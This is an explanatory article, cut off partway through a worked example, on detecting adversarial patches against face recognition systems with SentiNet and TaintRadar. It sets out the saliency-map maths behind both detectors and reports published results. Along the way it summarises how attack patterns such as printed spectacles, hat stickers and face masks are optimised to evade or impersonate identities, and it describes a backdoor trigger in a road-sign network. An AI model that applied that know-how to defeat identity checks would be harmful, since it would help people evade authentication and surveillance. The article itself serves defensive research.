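# Detecting adversarial patches on face recognition systems by testing salient image regions

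## What is an adversarial patch on a face, and why might a saliency map reveal it?

Face recognition software takes a photograph of a face and returns an identity, or decides whether the face matches one already on file. Phones use it to unlock, banks use it to check customers, and surveillance systems run it on camera footage. An adversarial patch is a small, contiguous area of an image, or a physical object in the scene, with a pattern optimised to change the software's output. The best-known example is a pair of spectacle frames with a printed pattern that makes the software identify the wearer as someone else, while people nearby see only patterned glasses.

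Some detectors look for patches using a saliency map, a heatmap of how strongly each part of an image influenced the model's output. They isolate the most influential part, called the salient region, and test it. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) pastes the region onto clean images and counts how often the model gives them the original image's label. TaintRadar, the detector in *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021), instead covers part of the region and measures how far the original label falls in the model's ranking.

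### From a photograph to a name

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) divides a typical system into a camera, a pre-processing step that cleans up the picture and brings the face into a standard position, and a recognition model. These models differ in what they output.

VGG-Face, a network that turns up throughout this literature, works from a fixed list. Parkhi and colleagues trained it on roughly 1,000 photographs of each of 2,622 celebrities. For any face it computes one raw score, or logit, per person on the list, and a last step known as softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

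p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The system answers with the name of the person who has the highest probability. It therefore gives even a stranger a celebrity's name, unless the operator sets a threshold, a minimum probability below which the system accepts no answer. The probabilities also rank everyone on the list, so a detector can check how far a label drops in the ranking when the image changes.

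Other networks, ArcFace and FaceNet among them, output no names at all. They convert a face into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that two photographs of one person give similar lists. The system then compares the new embedding with stored ones, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A camera system, as described in *Adversarial Mask* (Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues, 2021), detects a face, aligns it, embeds it, finds the stored embedding with the highest similarity, and confirms that identity only if the similarity passes a threshold. This is called identification. Verification uses the same comparison to decide whether two faces belong to the same person. For ArcFace, *AdvHat* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019) gives thresholds from 0.328 to 0.823, depending on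 how many false matches the operator tolerates.

### What the attacker changes

Write x for the clean image, d for the pattern, and m for a location mask that is 1 where the patch sits and 0 everywhere else. The patched image x′ is then, pixel by pixel:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · d

A skin pixel of brightness 180 that lies under a frame of brightness 40 becomes 40. A pixel on the chin, where m is 0, keeps its value. The mask limits where the attacker can change the image, but not by how much. The older kind of adversarial attack instead changes every pixel by an amount too small to see.

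Physical attackers have a practical reason to prefer patches. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) first simulated attacks that could alter any pixel on the face. These always succeeded, and they changed face pixels by only 1.7 on average. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, so these attacks could not have been carried out physically. The paper then confined the changes to a pair of eyeglass frames that filled about 6.5% of a 224 × 224 image, or about 3,300 pixels. When inserted digitally, the frames still made VGG-Face return a chosen wrong person in 91.67% of attempts.

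Sharif and colleagues find d by optimisation. They start with frames in one solid colour, render them onto photographs of the wearer, and adjust the colours to raise the probability of the target, for at most 300 rounds. In each round they shift the frames by up to three pixels and rotate them by up to four degrees, so that the pattern still works if the glasses slip. For the frames they print, they also penalise sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels, which cameras capture badly, and colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

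In an impersonation attack, the wearer wants the system to identify them as a particular other person. In a dodging attack, the wearer only wants to avoid being correctly identified. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *SAP-DIFF*, regard impersonation as the more severe threat because it lets an attacker act as a legitimate user, whereas dodging mostly makes authentication fail. A model with a fixed list of names and no threshold always outputs some name, so a dodging patch produces a wrong label, but on a system with a threshold it may produce no label.

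Attacks also differ in how many people they work for, and this difference matters more for detection. A universal attack works on almost any input, so one printed patch can fool the model whoever wears it. A partial attack works for one person or a few, because the attacker computed the pattern from photographs of that person. SentiNet was designed to catch universal attacks. Li and colleagues built TaintRadar to catch partial ones too, with spectacles as their main example. Universal patterns are harder to optimise and tend to succeed less often, according to the survey by Wang and colleagues, while partial patterns have to be computed again for each wearer.

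### Patches that people have worn

*Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide or change facial identity, lists spectacle frames, fabric masks and medical bandages among the objects that researchers have turned into patches. Three older examples have shaped the field.

Sharif and colleagues' spectacles are partial attacks and can serve either goal. The team printed frames on glossy photo paper, at about 22 cents a pair, and glued them onto real glasses. One of the researchers, a 41-year-old man, passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of his photographs. The network in that test was small and trained to recognize ten people, and the rate fell to 48.48% when the team also required a minimum probability for a match. Results depended heavily on the pairing of wearer and target. Another wearer passed as the actor Clive Owen in 16.13% of photographs, and in none with that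 minimum.

Komkov and Petiushko's hat sticker is a partial attack for evading recognition. It is a plain printed rectangle, computed for one wearer against ArcFace and stuck on a hat pulled low over the forehead. Ten people tried the attack under fixed lighting. For most, the similarity to their own stored embedding dropped by more than 0.5, and for nine it ended at 0.2 or less, below even the loosest ArcFace threshold given above. The two wearers with smaller drops were children under ten, whose similarity was lower to begin with.

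Zolfi and colleagues created a universal attack by optimising a single pattern over photographs of 100 people. They printed it on a fabric face mask, an object that drew no attention during the pandemic. In a simulated security-camera setting, the system identified 3.34% of the people who wore it. It identified at least 83.34% with every other mask they tried, including an ordinary blue disposable one, so the pattern caused the drop rather than the covering of the mouth.

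Printed attacks have since become easier to make. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) presents a universal grey forehead patch for evading recognition. The method needs about 10,000 queries to ArcFace but no access to the model's internals. It adds soft blobs to a blank rectangle one at a time, keeping whichever blob most lowers the similarity score. When ten people wore the patch while walking towards a camera, ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames. FaceNet, which the researchers had not used to make the patch, misidentified them in 92% to 99%. The FaceNet figure somewhat overstates the pattern's effect. In digital tests on one set of photographs, a plain grey rectangle defeated FaceNet 15.9% of the time, against 2.3% for ArcFace, and a piece of someone else's forehead defeated FaceNet 68.2%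 of the time.

*From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial attack that displays a personal pattern on a phone screen held near the mouth, instead of on paper. In tests with five volunteers, the two versions of the attack made a commercial face recognition camera fail to recognise the volunteers in 48% and 56% of trials. Face paint is a borderline case of an adversarial patch. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) describes optimised stripes and chevrons, tested on 20 people, that spread over much of the face, so there is no small region for a detector to find.

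### How Grad-CAM marks a region

SentiNet uses the saliency method Grad-CAM, and TaintRadar uses a modified form of it. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (*Grad-CAM*, 2016) designed the method for convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that record how strongly the filter responded at each place. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, where the filters respond to things like object parts and the maps still show their location.

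Call these maps A_1, A_2 and so on, and let y be the logit of the label in question. For every cell of every map, Grad-CAM computes the gradient, meaning how much y would rise if that cell's value rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over the Z cells of map k gives the weight of that map:

α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_i Σ_j ∂y / ∂A_k(i, j)

The heatmap L is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero:

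L = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A_k )

The step that sets negative cells to zero is called ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues include it to keep only the places that raise the label's score, because negative cells probably belong to some other label.

A made-up example with two 2 × 2 feature maps shows the calculation. The gradients average 0.5 for map 1 and −0.25 for map 2, and these averages are the maps' weights.

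| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | Gradient, map 1 | Gradient, map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.25 × map 2 | After ReLU | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Top right | 8 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column turns the heatmap into a mask, which marks each pixel as salient or not. Both detectors use a cut-off of 15% of the maximum, a value that Selvaraju and colleagues used to draw boxes around objects. Here the maximum is 4, so the cut-off is 0.6. Both right-hand cells pass, although the bottom one has only a quarter of the top one's influence. The salient region is therefore the right half of the image.

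The detectors' masks tend to be large because the heatmap cut-off is low. The cut-off is also relative to the image's own maximum, so a clean photograph yields a mask just as an attacked one does. The heatmap is coarse as well. On a VGG network with a 224 × 224 input, it has 14 × 14 cells, each covering 16 × 16 pixels, so a thin spectacle rim shares its cells with the skin beside it. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, whereas the older method of covering one piece of the image at a time and rerunning the model typically takes at least ten times as much computation. Grad-CAM also doesn't require knowing who is in the picture, because the detector computes the heatmap for whatever label the model returned.

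### The idea behind the detectors

A heatmap shows which image regions influenced the system's answer, but influence alone doesn't indicate an attack. A detector must also distinguish a region that legitimately supports an answer from one that forces it. Both detectors rely on the same observation about what a small patch must achieve.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a clean photograph gives the wearer a logit of 12 and the intended target a logit of 5. To change the answer, a pair of frames has to close a gap of seven with about a fifteenth of the pixels, while the rest of the face still provides evidence for the wearer. The frames can raise the target's score or lower the wearer's. Li and colleagues argue that a successful patch generally does both, and also lowers the scores of a large group of other labels. Either way, most of the evidence for the new answer is now in one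 small region, which a heatmap for that answer should highlight.

If the salient region contains an adversarial patch, pasting that region onto a photograph of another person should make the model give that photograph the same label. Chou and colleagues base their transplant test on this, reasoning that small harmless objects seldom overwhelm a model's prediction. For example, a face stays recognisable when ordinary glasses from another photograph are pasted onto it. Covering the region in the original photograph should also move the label down the list, possibly a long way, because little else in the picture supported it. Li and colleagues use this as their removal test. On a clean face, covering an equally small area should lower the correct person's score somewhat but leave them near the top.

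The transplant test works only if the patch is at least fairly universal. Frames that close a gap of seven on one wearer may not be enough for someone else with a gap of fifteen, in which case the label does not transfer with the region. The removal test uses the original photograph, so it should also catch a partial attack. Both tests require a label to track, and a dodging patch may not produce one on a system with a threshold.

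### Why faces are a hard case

The argument above works best when the evidence in a clean image is spread out and the evidence from a patch is concentrated. Li and colleagues describe a photograph of a cat in which the ear and the tail both support the answer but are in different parts of the image. Clean and attacked faces differ much less in this respect, because a clean face also has one compact influential region, in the middle.

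*Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021) compared saliency methods on VGG-Face, including Grad-CAM and two related methods. The heatmaps most often highlighted the central area of the face, whoever the person was, which made them uninformative as explanations. *Explainable Face Recognition* (2020) reports something similar for networks that output embeddings. Saliency computed from the layers nearest the output, which Grad-CAM uses, covered the eyes and nose as a single region, while saliency from layers closer to the image picked out separate spots.

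Patches also sit in or near that area, because it is where they work. Komkov and Petiushko found that their sticker worked better the closer it was to the eyes, and the optimised patterns looked to them like raised eyebrows. Kaznacheev and colleagues trimmed their forehead patch from different sides. Removing the top edge made little difference, but removing the strip just above the eyebrows almost eliminated the effect. Spectacle-shaped patches lie across the eyes. A heatmap for a patched face can therefore merge the patch with the features around it. Chou and colleagues show such a case, where a face network's heatmap covered both a planted pattern in the corner and the face itself.

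The removal test can raise a false alarm on a clean face if the mask covers most of it, because hiding that much of the face also makes the correct person's label fall. Li and colleagues give the relatively large salient region on clean faces as one reason TaintRadar does worse on VGG-Face than on ordinary scenes.

However, Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out that modern recognition models use information from across the whole face, and cite earlier work in which models still performed well with the most salient pixels obscured. If that holds generally, a model should still recognise a clean face after a small salient area is removed, as the removal test requires. The main difficulty would then be making the mask small enough, and a 14 × 14 grid with a 15% cut-off is a poor starting point.

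### Counting catches and false alarms

A detector's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images it flags. Neither means much alone, since a detector that flagged every image would score 100% on both. Li and colleagues first choose an acceptable FPR, such as 6%, then tune the detector on clean photographs to meet it and measure the resulting TPR.

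The TPR usually has a restricted denominator, because researchers count only attacks that fooled the model:

TPR = successful attacks flagged / successful attacks

In their face experiment, Chou and colleagues made 400 attacked images, of which 368 produced the intended wrong name, and they computed the TPR over those 368. Li and colleagues did the same with the 978 successes out of 1,000 digital spectacle attacks. This is reasonable because a patch that changes nothing leaves the detector no wrong label to test. However, a reader also needs the attack's success rate to know how often an attacker gets through. If half of 100 attempts fool the model and the detector flags 80% of those, ten of the 100 attempts succeed unnoticed.

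It can also leave very few cases to count. When three of the TaintRadar researchers wore printed spectacles in front of a camera, one pair fooled the model in 4.94% of 386 video frames, so that wearer's TPR is based on about 19 frames.

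## How does SentiNet find and test a suspicious region?

SentiNet runs its transplant test on one image at a time, using the model it protects. Chou and colleagues revised their SentiNet paper in 2020. They also wrote a shorter workshop version, which describes the same algorithm but leaves out the pseudocode for the final decision and most of the results.

The SentiNet paper's main example is a sticker designed by Brown and colleagues. It makes a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classify a picture as "toaster" regardless of what else is in it.

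### Finding other labels in the picture

Suppose a photograph shows a dog beside the toaster patch, and the model classifies it as "toaster". A Grad-CAM heatmap for that label should cover the patch, but it may also cover part of the dog. SentiNet therefore looks for labels that the model would give to the rest of the picture and subtracts their regions from the toaster heatmap.

SentiNet starts with selective search, an image-processing algorithm that uses edges and patterns to split a picture into many segments. It runs the model on each segment and records the top label and its probability, called the confidence. The patch fills only a small part of the picture, so many segments contain none of it, and the model has a fair chance of labelling those correctly. SentiNet drops every segment that the model labels "toaster" and keeps the k most confident labels among the rest.

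Chou and colleagues recommend setting k slightly above the number of labels that apply to a typical image. They set k to 2 because ImageNet photographs average about 1.5 labels. A portrait has fewer separate objects for this step to identify. A network like VGG-Face will still assign somebody's name to a segment that shows only a cheek, even though the cheek isn't a separate object with its own label.

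### Cutting out the region

SentiNet next computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted label and for each of the k other labels, and turns each heatmap into a mask with the 15% cut-off. Call the predicted label's mask M_y and the other two M_1 and M_2. The candidate regions are then:

M_y,  M_y minus M_1,  M_y minus M_2

"Minus" means removing the pixels that the two masks share. In the dog photograph, M_y might cover the patch and the dog's head, while M_1, the mask for "dog", covers the head and chest. Subtracting M_1 leaves only the patch. In Chou and colleagues' face network example, the heatmap covered both the planted pattern and the face, and the subtraction isolated the pattern.

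The algorithm subtracts each of the other two masks from M_y separately. It also keeps M_y as a candidate in case a subtraction removes too much. For example, if the "dog" heatmap covered part of the toaster patch, the subtraction would remove that part, and what remained might be too small to fool the classifier. This is more likely with spectacles than with a pattern in the corner, because the heatmaps for two people can overlap so much that subtracting one mask from the other removes most of the frames.

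### The transplant test and its control

SentiNet pastes each candidate region onto a set of clean test images, 100 in the experiments on ImageNet. Let x be the suspicious image, m the region's mask, t a clean test image and s a meaningless pattern such as random noise. The algorithm makes two versions of every test image:

t_region = (1 − m) · t + m · x

t_noise = (1 − m) · t + m · s

This is the same operation that adds a patch to a picture. The region keeps its original position, so a pair of glasses should end up over the next person's eyes if the system has aligned all the faces the same way.

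The first measurement, F, is the share of the t_region images to which the model assigns the same label as the suspicious image. The paper's prose and a set of university slides, *Lecture 9 Defenses against Poisoning Attacks* (Vakanski, 2024), describe this more loosely as counting misclassified images. In the pseudocode, if the model labels the suspicious image "toaster", a test image counts only if the model also labels it "toaster". A region that causes a different wrong label each time therefore scores close to zero.

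F is in effect an estimate of how universal the patch is. If a patch fools the model on a share p of all pictures, and the mask has captured the whole patch, F should come out near p. With n test images the standard error of the estimate is:

√( p(1 − p) / n )

The toaster patch fooled the model on 84.5% of the photographs that Chou and colleagues tried. If a patch that strong were tested on 100 images, the standard error would be about 3.6 percentage points, so 100 images are plenty to distinguish it from an ordinary object that makes the model predict the object's label 5% of the time when pasted onto other images.

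However, a harmless region can also have a high F if it is large. For example, the mask for a clean portrait may cover most of the face. Pasting this region onto a photograph of someone else replaces that person's face, so the model correctly returns the first person's name. Chou and colleagues describe the general problem as occlusion, where any large region hides what the model should recognise.

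The t_noise images are the control for this, hiding exactly the same pixels with meaningless content. The second measurement, A, is the model's average confidence on these images. A stays high if the region is small, because most of the test image is still visible, and drops if the region covers the whole face. A therefore measures how much the region obstructs the model. The region's size in pixels is only a rough guide to this, since a strip across the eyes may obstruct more than a larger block in the corner.

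The average confidence covers all the test images, including those where the region didn't fool the model. It counts the model's confidence in whatever label it returns, right or wrong. If the filling pattern made the model confidently wrong, the average would stay high, as if the pattern had no effect, so the pattern has to be one that the model responds to weakly. Chou and colleagues normally use random noise, but they also tried a checkerboard on faces and got almost the same results.

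With k set to 2, there are three candidate regions. Each requires two versions of 100 test images, so the system must classify 600 pictures for every photograph it receives. The pseudocode is also incomplete. It takes all the regions together but returns only one pair of numbers, and it has no rule for when some regions look adversarial and others don't. The cautious choice would be to flag the image if any region looks adversarial, but this would give every clean image three chances to cause a false alarm.

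### Separating patches from ordinary regions

Each region can be plotted as a point using the two measurements. In Vakanski's description, the horizontal axis shows average confidence and the vertical axis shows the number of images fooled. Patches cluster at the top right because they fool the model on many images and obstruct little of each one. Small harmless regions should fall at the bottom right, and large harmless ones further to the left.

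Chou and colleagues use only clean points to fit the boundary, and treat anything that lies too far outside the clean group as an attack. In the workshop version, they call this a one-class classifier. A parabola would separate the clean points from the attacks in one of their plots, but fitting a line between two groups requires examples of both, and they wanted to catch attacks that nobody had seen before.

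To build it, SentiNet runs the earlier steps on clean images and plots the results. It divides the horizontal axis into intervals, takes the highest clean point in each, and fits a smooth curve f to those points by least squares. For a new image it then finds the shortest distance from the image's point to the curve:

distance = min over a of √( (a − A)² + (f(a) − F)² )

SentiNet uses COBYLA, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to do the minimising. It raises an alarm if the point lies outside the curve by more than a threshold d.

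The paper's text and pseudocode differ on how to set d. The text calculates d from the distances of clean examples that lie outside the curve. This makes sense because a few clean points will lie above a fitted curve, and d allows for them. The pseudocode instead includes a clean point when f(x) > y, which selects the points below the curve, on the clean side. It then adds up their distances and divides by the number of all clean points. Swapping the axes wouldn't reconcile the two versions, since the top right lies outside a falling curve either way.

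The difference could be large. Suppose that five of 100 clean points lie above the curve, at an average distance of 0.02, and 95 lie below it, at an average distance of 0.20. Averaging over the five points above the curve gives a d of 0.02. Following the pseudocode gives 95 × 0.20 / 100, or 0.19, so the detector lets far more inputs through. The comparison sign is probably a slip, but anyone who reimplements SentiNet has to choose a version, which affects both how many attacks it detects and how many false alarms it raises.

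With either version, the operator has to build the curve first and then measure the false positive rate on further clean images, whereas Li and colleagues start from an acceptable rate with TaintRadar. The curve also depends on a few extreme points, so one odd photograph in the clean set can raise it.

### An invented example

In this example with made-up numbers, a face recognition system has a fixed list of names, and its operator has 100 clean, aligned portraits for testing. The curve fitted to the clean points is f(a) = 0.95 − 0.9a².

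For example, a face recognition system receives three photographs. The first shows a stranger with a universal patch on the forehead, whom the system misidentifies as Anna. The second is a clean photograph of Ben in ordinary glasses. The third is a clean photograph of Carla in which Grad-CAM has marked most of the face.

| Region | Share of test portraits that take on its label (F) | Average confidence with noise (A) | Height of the curve at A | Verdict |
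|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead patch, "Anna" | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.22 | Flagged |
| Ordinary glasses, "Ben" | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.25 | Passed |
| Most of a clean face, "Carla" | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.89 | Passed |

The patch and Ben's glasses obstruct the test portraits about equally, so the control doesn't distinguish them, but the patch makes the system identify 88 people as Anna while the glasses make it identify only three as Ben. The patch and Carla's face both cause most of the portraits to be given their label, and only the control shows that Carla's region does this by covering everything up. A rule that flagged any region with an F above 0.5 would have wrongly flagged Carla's.

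The patch lies about 0.39 from the nearest point of the curve, so SentiNet flags it whether d is 0.02 or 0.19. For a weaker patch, the result could depend on d. If the patch made the system identify only 40 of the 100 portraits as Anna, with the same control confidence of 0.90, it would lie about 0.10 from the curve. SentiNet would flag it under the rule in the text, where d is 0.02, but not under the rule in the pseudocode, where d is 0.19.

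### Results on objects and road signs

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on objects, road signs and faces. In the face experiment, an attacker had planted the pattern in the network itself, and SentiNet caught nearly all of the attacks. The results for objects and signs were more mixed.

| Attack | Successful attacks flagged | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One toaster patch, inserted digitally | 333 of 338 (98.5%) | 4.8% |
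| Two toaster patches, inserted digitally | 366 or 368 of 369 (99.2% or 99.7%) | 4.8% |
| Yellow flower on stop signs | 114 of 134 (85%) | 13.1% |
| Printed toaster patch, video frames | 93.7% of 541 | 9.8% |

SentiNet's developers first tested it by placing the patch at random positions on 400 ImageNet photographs. The patch filled about a quarter of each picture, roughly four times the share taken up by Sharif and colleagues' spectacle frames. It fooled an ordinary VGG-16 network 338 times, and SentiNet missed five of those, so about one attempt in 80 succeeded unnoticed. Li and colleagues later rebuilt SentiNet and obtained a true positive rate of 98.11% and a false positive rate of about 4% on the same kind of attack, so the result doesn't depend on the original team's code.

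Two patches in one picture fooled the network more often than one did, 369 times in 400. SentiNet caught 368 of these according to the paper's text, or 366 according to the 99.2% in its results table. Either way, it did at least as well as against one patch. In 97.4% of cases, its masks covered substantial parts of both patches as separate areas. SentiNet can do this because it keeps every part of the heatmap above the cut-off. Selvaraju and colleagues used the same cut-off to locate objects but kept only the largest connected piece.

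Gu and colleagues had poisoned the road-sign network to make a yellow flower a hidden trigger. They added stop signs with the flower to its training data and labelled them as warning signs. Chou and colleagues put the flower just below the word "stop" on 145 photographs of signs. The trigger worked on 134, and SentiNet missed 20 of those. SentiNet also raised false alarms on 19 of the 145 clean signs. The paper's text mislabels these 19 as 14.8% false negatives, but 19 of 145 is 13.1%, the false positive rate in its table.

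Chou and colleagues think coarse heatmaps are the likely cause. Grad-CAM used a 12 × 12 grid in this network, against 16 × 16 in their face network, so each cell covered almost 80% more of the picture. A mask made of larger cells is more likely to include parts of the sign around the flower. SentiNet then copies those parts onto the test images along with the flower, which changes both the number of images that fool the network and the network's confidence. On the plot, clean and attacked signs were widely scattered, and some of each fell on the wrong side of the curve.

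This explanation fits the false alarms well, but the missed attacks may have a second cause, which the experiment doesn't separate from the first. The poisoned training images showed the flower on stop signs, whereas the clean test images came from every class of sign. If the network had partly learned "a stop sign with a flower" as the trigger, rather than the flower alone, the flower would transfer the label to a speed-limit sign less reliably.

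In the last test, Chou and colleagues filmed a banana in various positions, with and without a printed patch next to it. Without SentiNet, the network was right on all 610 clean frames and wrong on all 541 frames with the patch. With the settings from the digital test, SentiNet flagged 93.7% of the attacked frames and passed 90.2% of the clean ones. Its false positive rate of 9.8% was about double the digital one, on footage of a single, easily recognised object. The paper's text describes the control pattern as a checkerboard, but its table lists random noise.

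A majority vote over every ten frames removed the errors, so the system classified the whole clean video correctly and rejected the whole attacked one. Voting helps when errors are scattered among correct frames. It would help less if a particular pose or lighting condition caused a long run of errors, and a system that checks a single photograph can't use it.

### What SentiNet needs to be true

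The most demanding assumption is that the patch is universal. Li and colleagues tested it by making toaster patches from one, four or sixteen photographs. A patch made from more photographs works on a wider range of pictures. Medium-sized patches in the lower right corner succeeded in at least 96% of attempts, regardless of how many photographs were used to make them. SentiNet's TPR was 81.28% for patches made from one photograph, 99.48% for four and 100% for sixteen. For smaller patches, it was 50.33%, 78.38% and 87.93%. Li and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the small patches' weaker effect on the clean test images.

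An extreme case in the same experiments was a set of patches made from one photograph but designed to work at several sizes. At the smallest size, they fooled the network in only 26 of 400 attempts, and SentiNet caught one of those 26. The sample is very small, but the transplant test should give this result for a partial attack. Spectacles fitted to one wearer would appear next to Ben's ordinary glasses on the plot, and SentiNet missed almost all of the spectacle attacks that Li and colleagues tried on VGG-Face.

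SentiNet also relies on the patch being small. If the patch is large, the noise that fills its region hides most of each test image, so confidence falls and the patch is plotted among large harmless regions like Carla's face. The patch should also be contiguous, although the test with two patches suggests that SentiNet can handle a few compact pieces.

Grad-CAM then has to find the patch, so the operator needs access to the network's internal gradients. If the mask misses half of the patch, SentiNet transplants only the other half, which may have no effect. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to cause this.

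The attack must also have succeeded and produced a label that SentiNet can look for on the test images. A dodging attack may not produce such a label. If a patch fails and the model gives the right name, SentiNet tests the region that led to that name and normally finds nothing unusual, but missing a failed patch does no harm.

The operator also needs clean test images, which Chou and colleagues note often come with a deployed model. SentiNet uses these images both to receive the transplanted regions and to fit the curve, so a poor set affects both steps. If the test portraits are sharp studio photographs and the camera delivers dim footage, the curve may not describe clean regions from that camera. The set also has to be free of patches. A single patched photograph would add a point at the top right of the plot, where attacks fall. Because the fit uses the highest point in each interval,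 that point would raise the curve there.

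## How does TaintRadar detect a patch by removing part of the image?

Most of TaintRadar's method consists of choosing which region of the photograph to cover, because covering too much makes a clean photograph look like an attack.

### How fast the label falls

Li and colleagues started with an experiment in which they removed an image's most important pixels 100 at a time and tracked how the model ranked the predicted label. Averaged over 200 images, the label's rank fell faster in attacked images than in clean ones. Each step removed only about 0.2% of the image, since the VGG networks they used take 224 × 224 inputs.

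TaintRadar turns this difference into a single number, the ranking change. The predicted label y starts in first place, because it is the model's answer. If r(y) is its place after the detector has covered a region, then:

ranking change = r(y) − 1

A label that stays first has a ranking change of 0, and one that drops to fourth has a ranking change of 3. A general loss of confidence affects rankings less than probabilities. Suppose a clean photograph gives the right person a logit of 12 and the next two people 5 and 4. If covering part of the face lowers the 12 to 7, the right person's probability drops from 99.9% to about 84%, but the ranking change is still 0. However, rankings don't measure the gaps between scores, so when many labels have nearly equal scores, a small disturbance can move one of them several places.

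The experiment compared averages, but a detector has to classify one image at a time. Its accuracy depends on how much the two groups overlap, and the overlap depends on which pixels the detector removes.

TaintRadar covers part of the image twice, because covering everything a Grad-CAM heatmap marks for the predicted label would not reliably separate attacked images from clean ones. In an attacked photograph, the marked region contains the patch. In a clean photograph of a dog, the region may be the entire dog, and covering it removes the evidence for "dog" just as covering a sticker removes the evidence for "toaster". A clean face has the same problem. TaintRadar therefore uses the first covering only to find which labels the region was suppressing. The second covers a smaller area, chosen because it was suppressing all of those labels at once.

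### The first region and the labels that rise

TaintRadar estimates the first region with a variant of Grad-CAM that starts from a loss function instead of a single logit. The loss rewards a high output for the predicted label and the suppression of other labels, so the region should include parts of the image that contribute to either.

The loss uses softened outputs, meaning probabilities that the detector computes after dividing every logit by a constant T, known as the temperature:

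s_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T), with T = 2

Dividing by 2 leaves the order of the labels unchanged but brings their probabilities closer together. The logarithm of s_y is a simple quantity that rewards both a high predicted label and low rivals, and its derivatives show what softening does:

∂ log s_y / ∂z_y = (1 − s_y) / T

∂ log s_y / ∂z_j = −s_j / T, for every other label j

The second line weights each rival in proportion to its softened probability. If three rivals have logits of 10, 8 and 6, the first receives 87% of their combined weight without softening, so the heatmap mostly reflects what suppresses that label. With T = 2, its share falls to 67%, and the other two have more influence on the region. This is useful if a patch suppresses a large group of labels, as Li and colleagues argue.

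TaintRadar then covers the estimated region with a filling pattern, such as random noise, and runs the model on the result. It compares the new logits with the original ones and keeps the K labels whose logits rose most, which are the labels the covered region had suppressed most. In an attacked image, these often include the correct label, because the patch is now hidden but the object is still visible.

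If TaintRadar stopped here and measured the ranking change, it would have the same problem as the obvious detector, because the first region can still be the whole object.

### What the suppression maps have in common

For each of the K labels, TaintRadar next finds the parts of the original photograph that lower that label's logit. It has to go back to the original for this, since the first filling has hidden the patch. The suppression map for a label l is its Grad-CAM heatmap with the sign of the weighted sum reversed before the ReLU step, which sets negative values to zero:

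L_l = ReLU( −Σ_k α_k · A_k )

Reversing the signs and then setting negative values to zero keeps the part of the heatmap that ordinary Grad-CAM discards. In the earlier 2 × 2 example, the weighted sums were 0.5, 4, −1 and 1, so only the bottom left cell remains, with a value of 1.

The idea comes from Selvaraju and colleagues, who called such maps counterfactual explanations and intended them to show people what would change a network's decision. Removing the contents of the highlighted region should make the network more confident in the label. Selvaraju and colleagues reversed the sign of the gradients rather than the sign of the weighted sum, which gives the same map.

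TaintRadar turns each of the K maps into a mask M_l with the 15% cut-off and keeps only the pixels that all the masks share:

M = M_1 ∩ M_2 ∩ … ∩ M_K

Clean photographs also produce masks, but these usually overlap less than the masks from a patched image. A patch that lowers the scores of many labels should appear in all K masks, and much of its area should remain in their intersection. In a clean photograph, different parts of the image usually lower the scores of different labels. A dog's ears may lower the score for "cat" and the lawn behind it may lower the score for "beach", so the masks have little in common.

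The intersection of several masks can shrink quickly. If nine masks each covered a random half of the image, they would share about 0.2% of it on average, which is less than one cell of a 14 × 14 heatmap. If thirteen masks each covered a random 80%, they would share about 5.5%, or 11 cells. Real masks aren't random, and on a tightly cropped face they are likely to be large and similar, so their intersection may shrink much less.

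TaintRadar covers the intersection M with the filling pattern and runs the model a final time. It raises an alarm if the ranking change of the original label is greater than a threshold, ΔR. If the masks do not overlap, there is nothing to cover and the ranking change is 0.

### An example with five names

In this invented example, a system can recognise five people, K is 2 and the threshold is 1. In the first photograph, Ben wears adversarial spectacles and the system identifies him as Anna. In the second, he wears ordinary glasses and the system identifies him as Ben. The table gives the logits for each photograph before filling and after each filling.

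| Label | Attacked: original | After first filling | After second filling | Clean: original | After first filling | After second filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 14 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben | 9 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| Carla | 2 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Dev | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Ella | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the attacked photograph, the first region covers the frames and some skin around them. Filling it raises Carla by 5 and Ben by 3, more than anyone else, so TaintRadar computes suppression masks for those two. Suppose Carla's mask covers the frames and the mouth, and Ben's covers the frames and one cheek. The masks share only the frames, so TaintRadar fills those, which leaves Anna in fourth place behind Ben, Carla and Dev. The ranking change of 3 exceeds the threshold, so TaintRadar raises an alarm.

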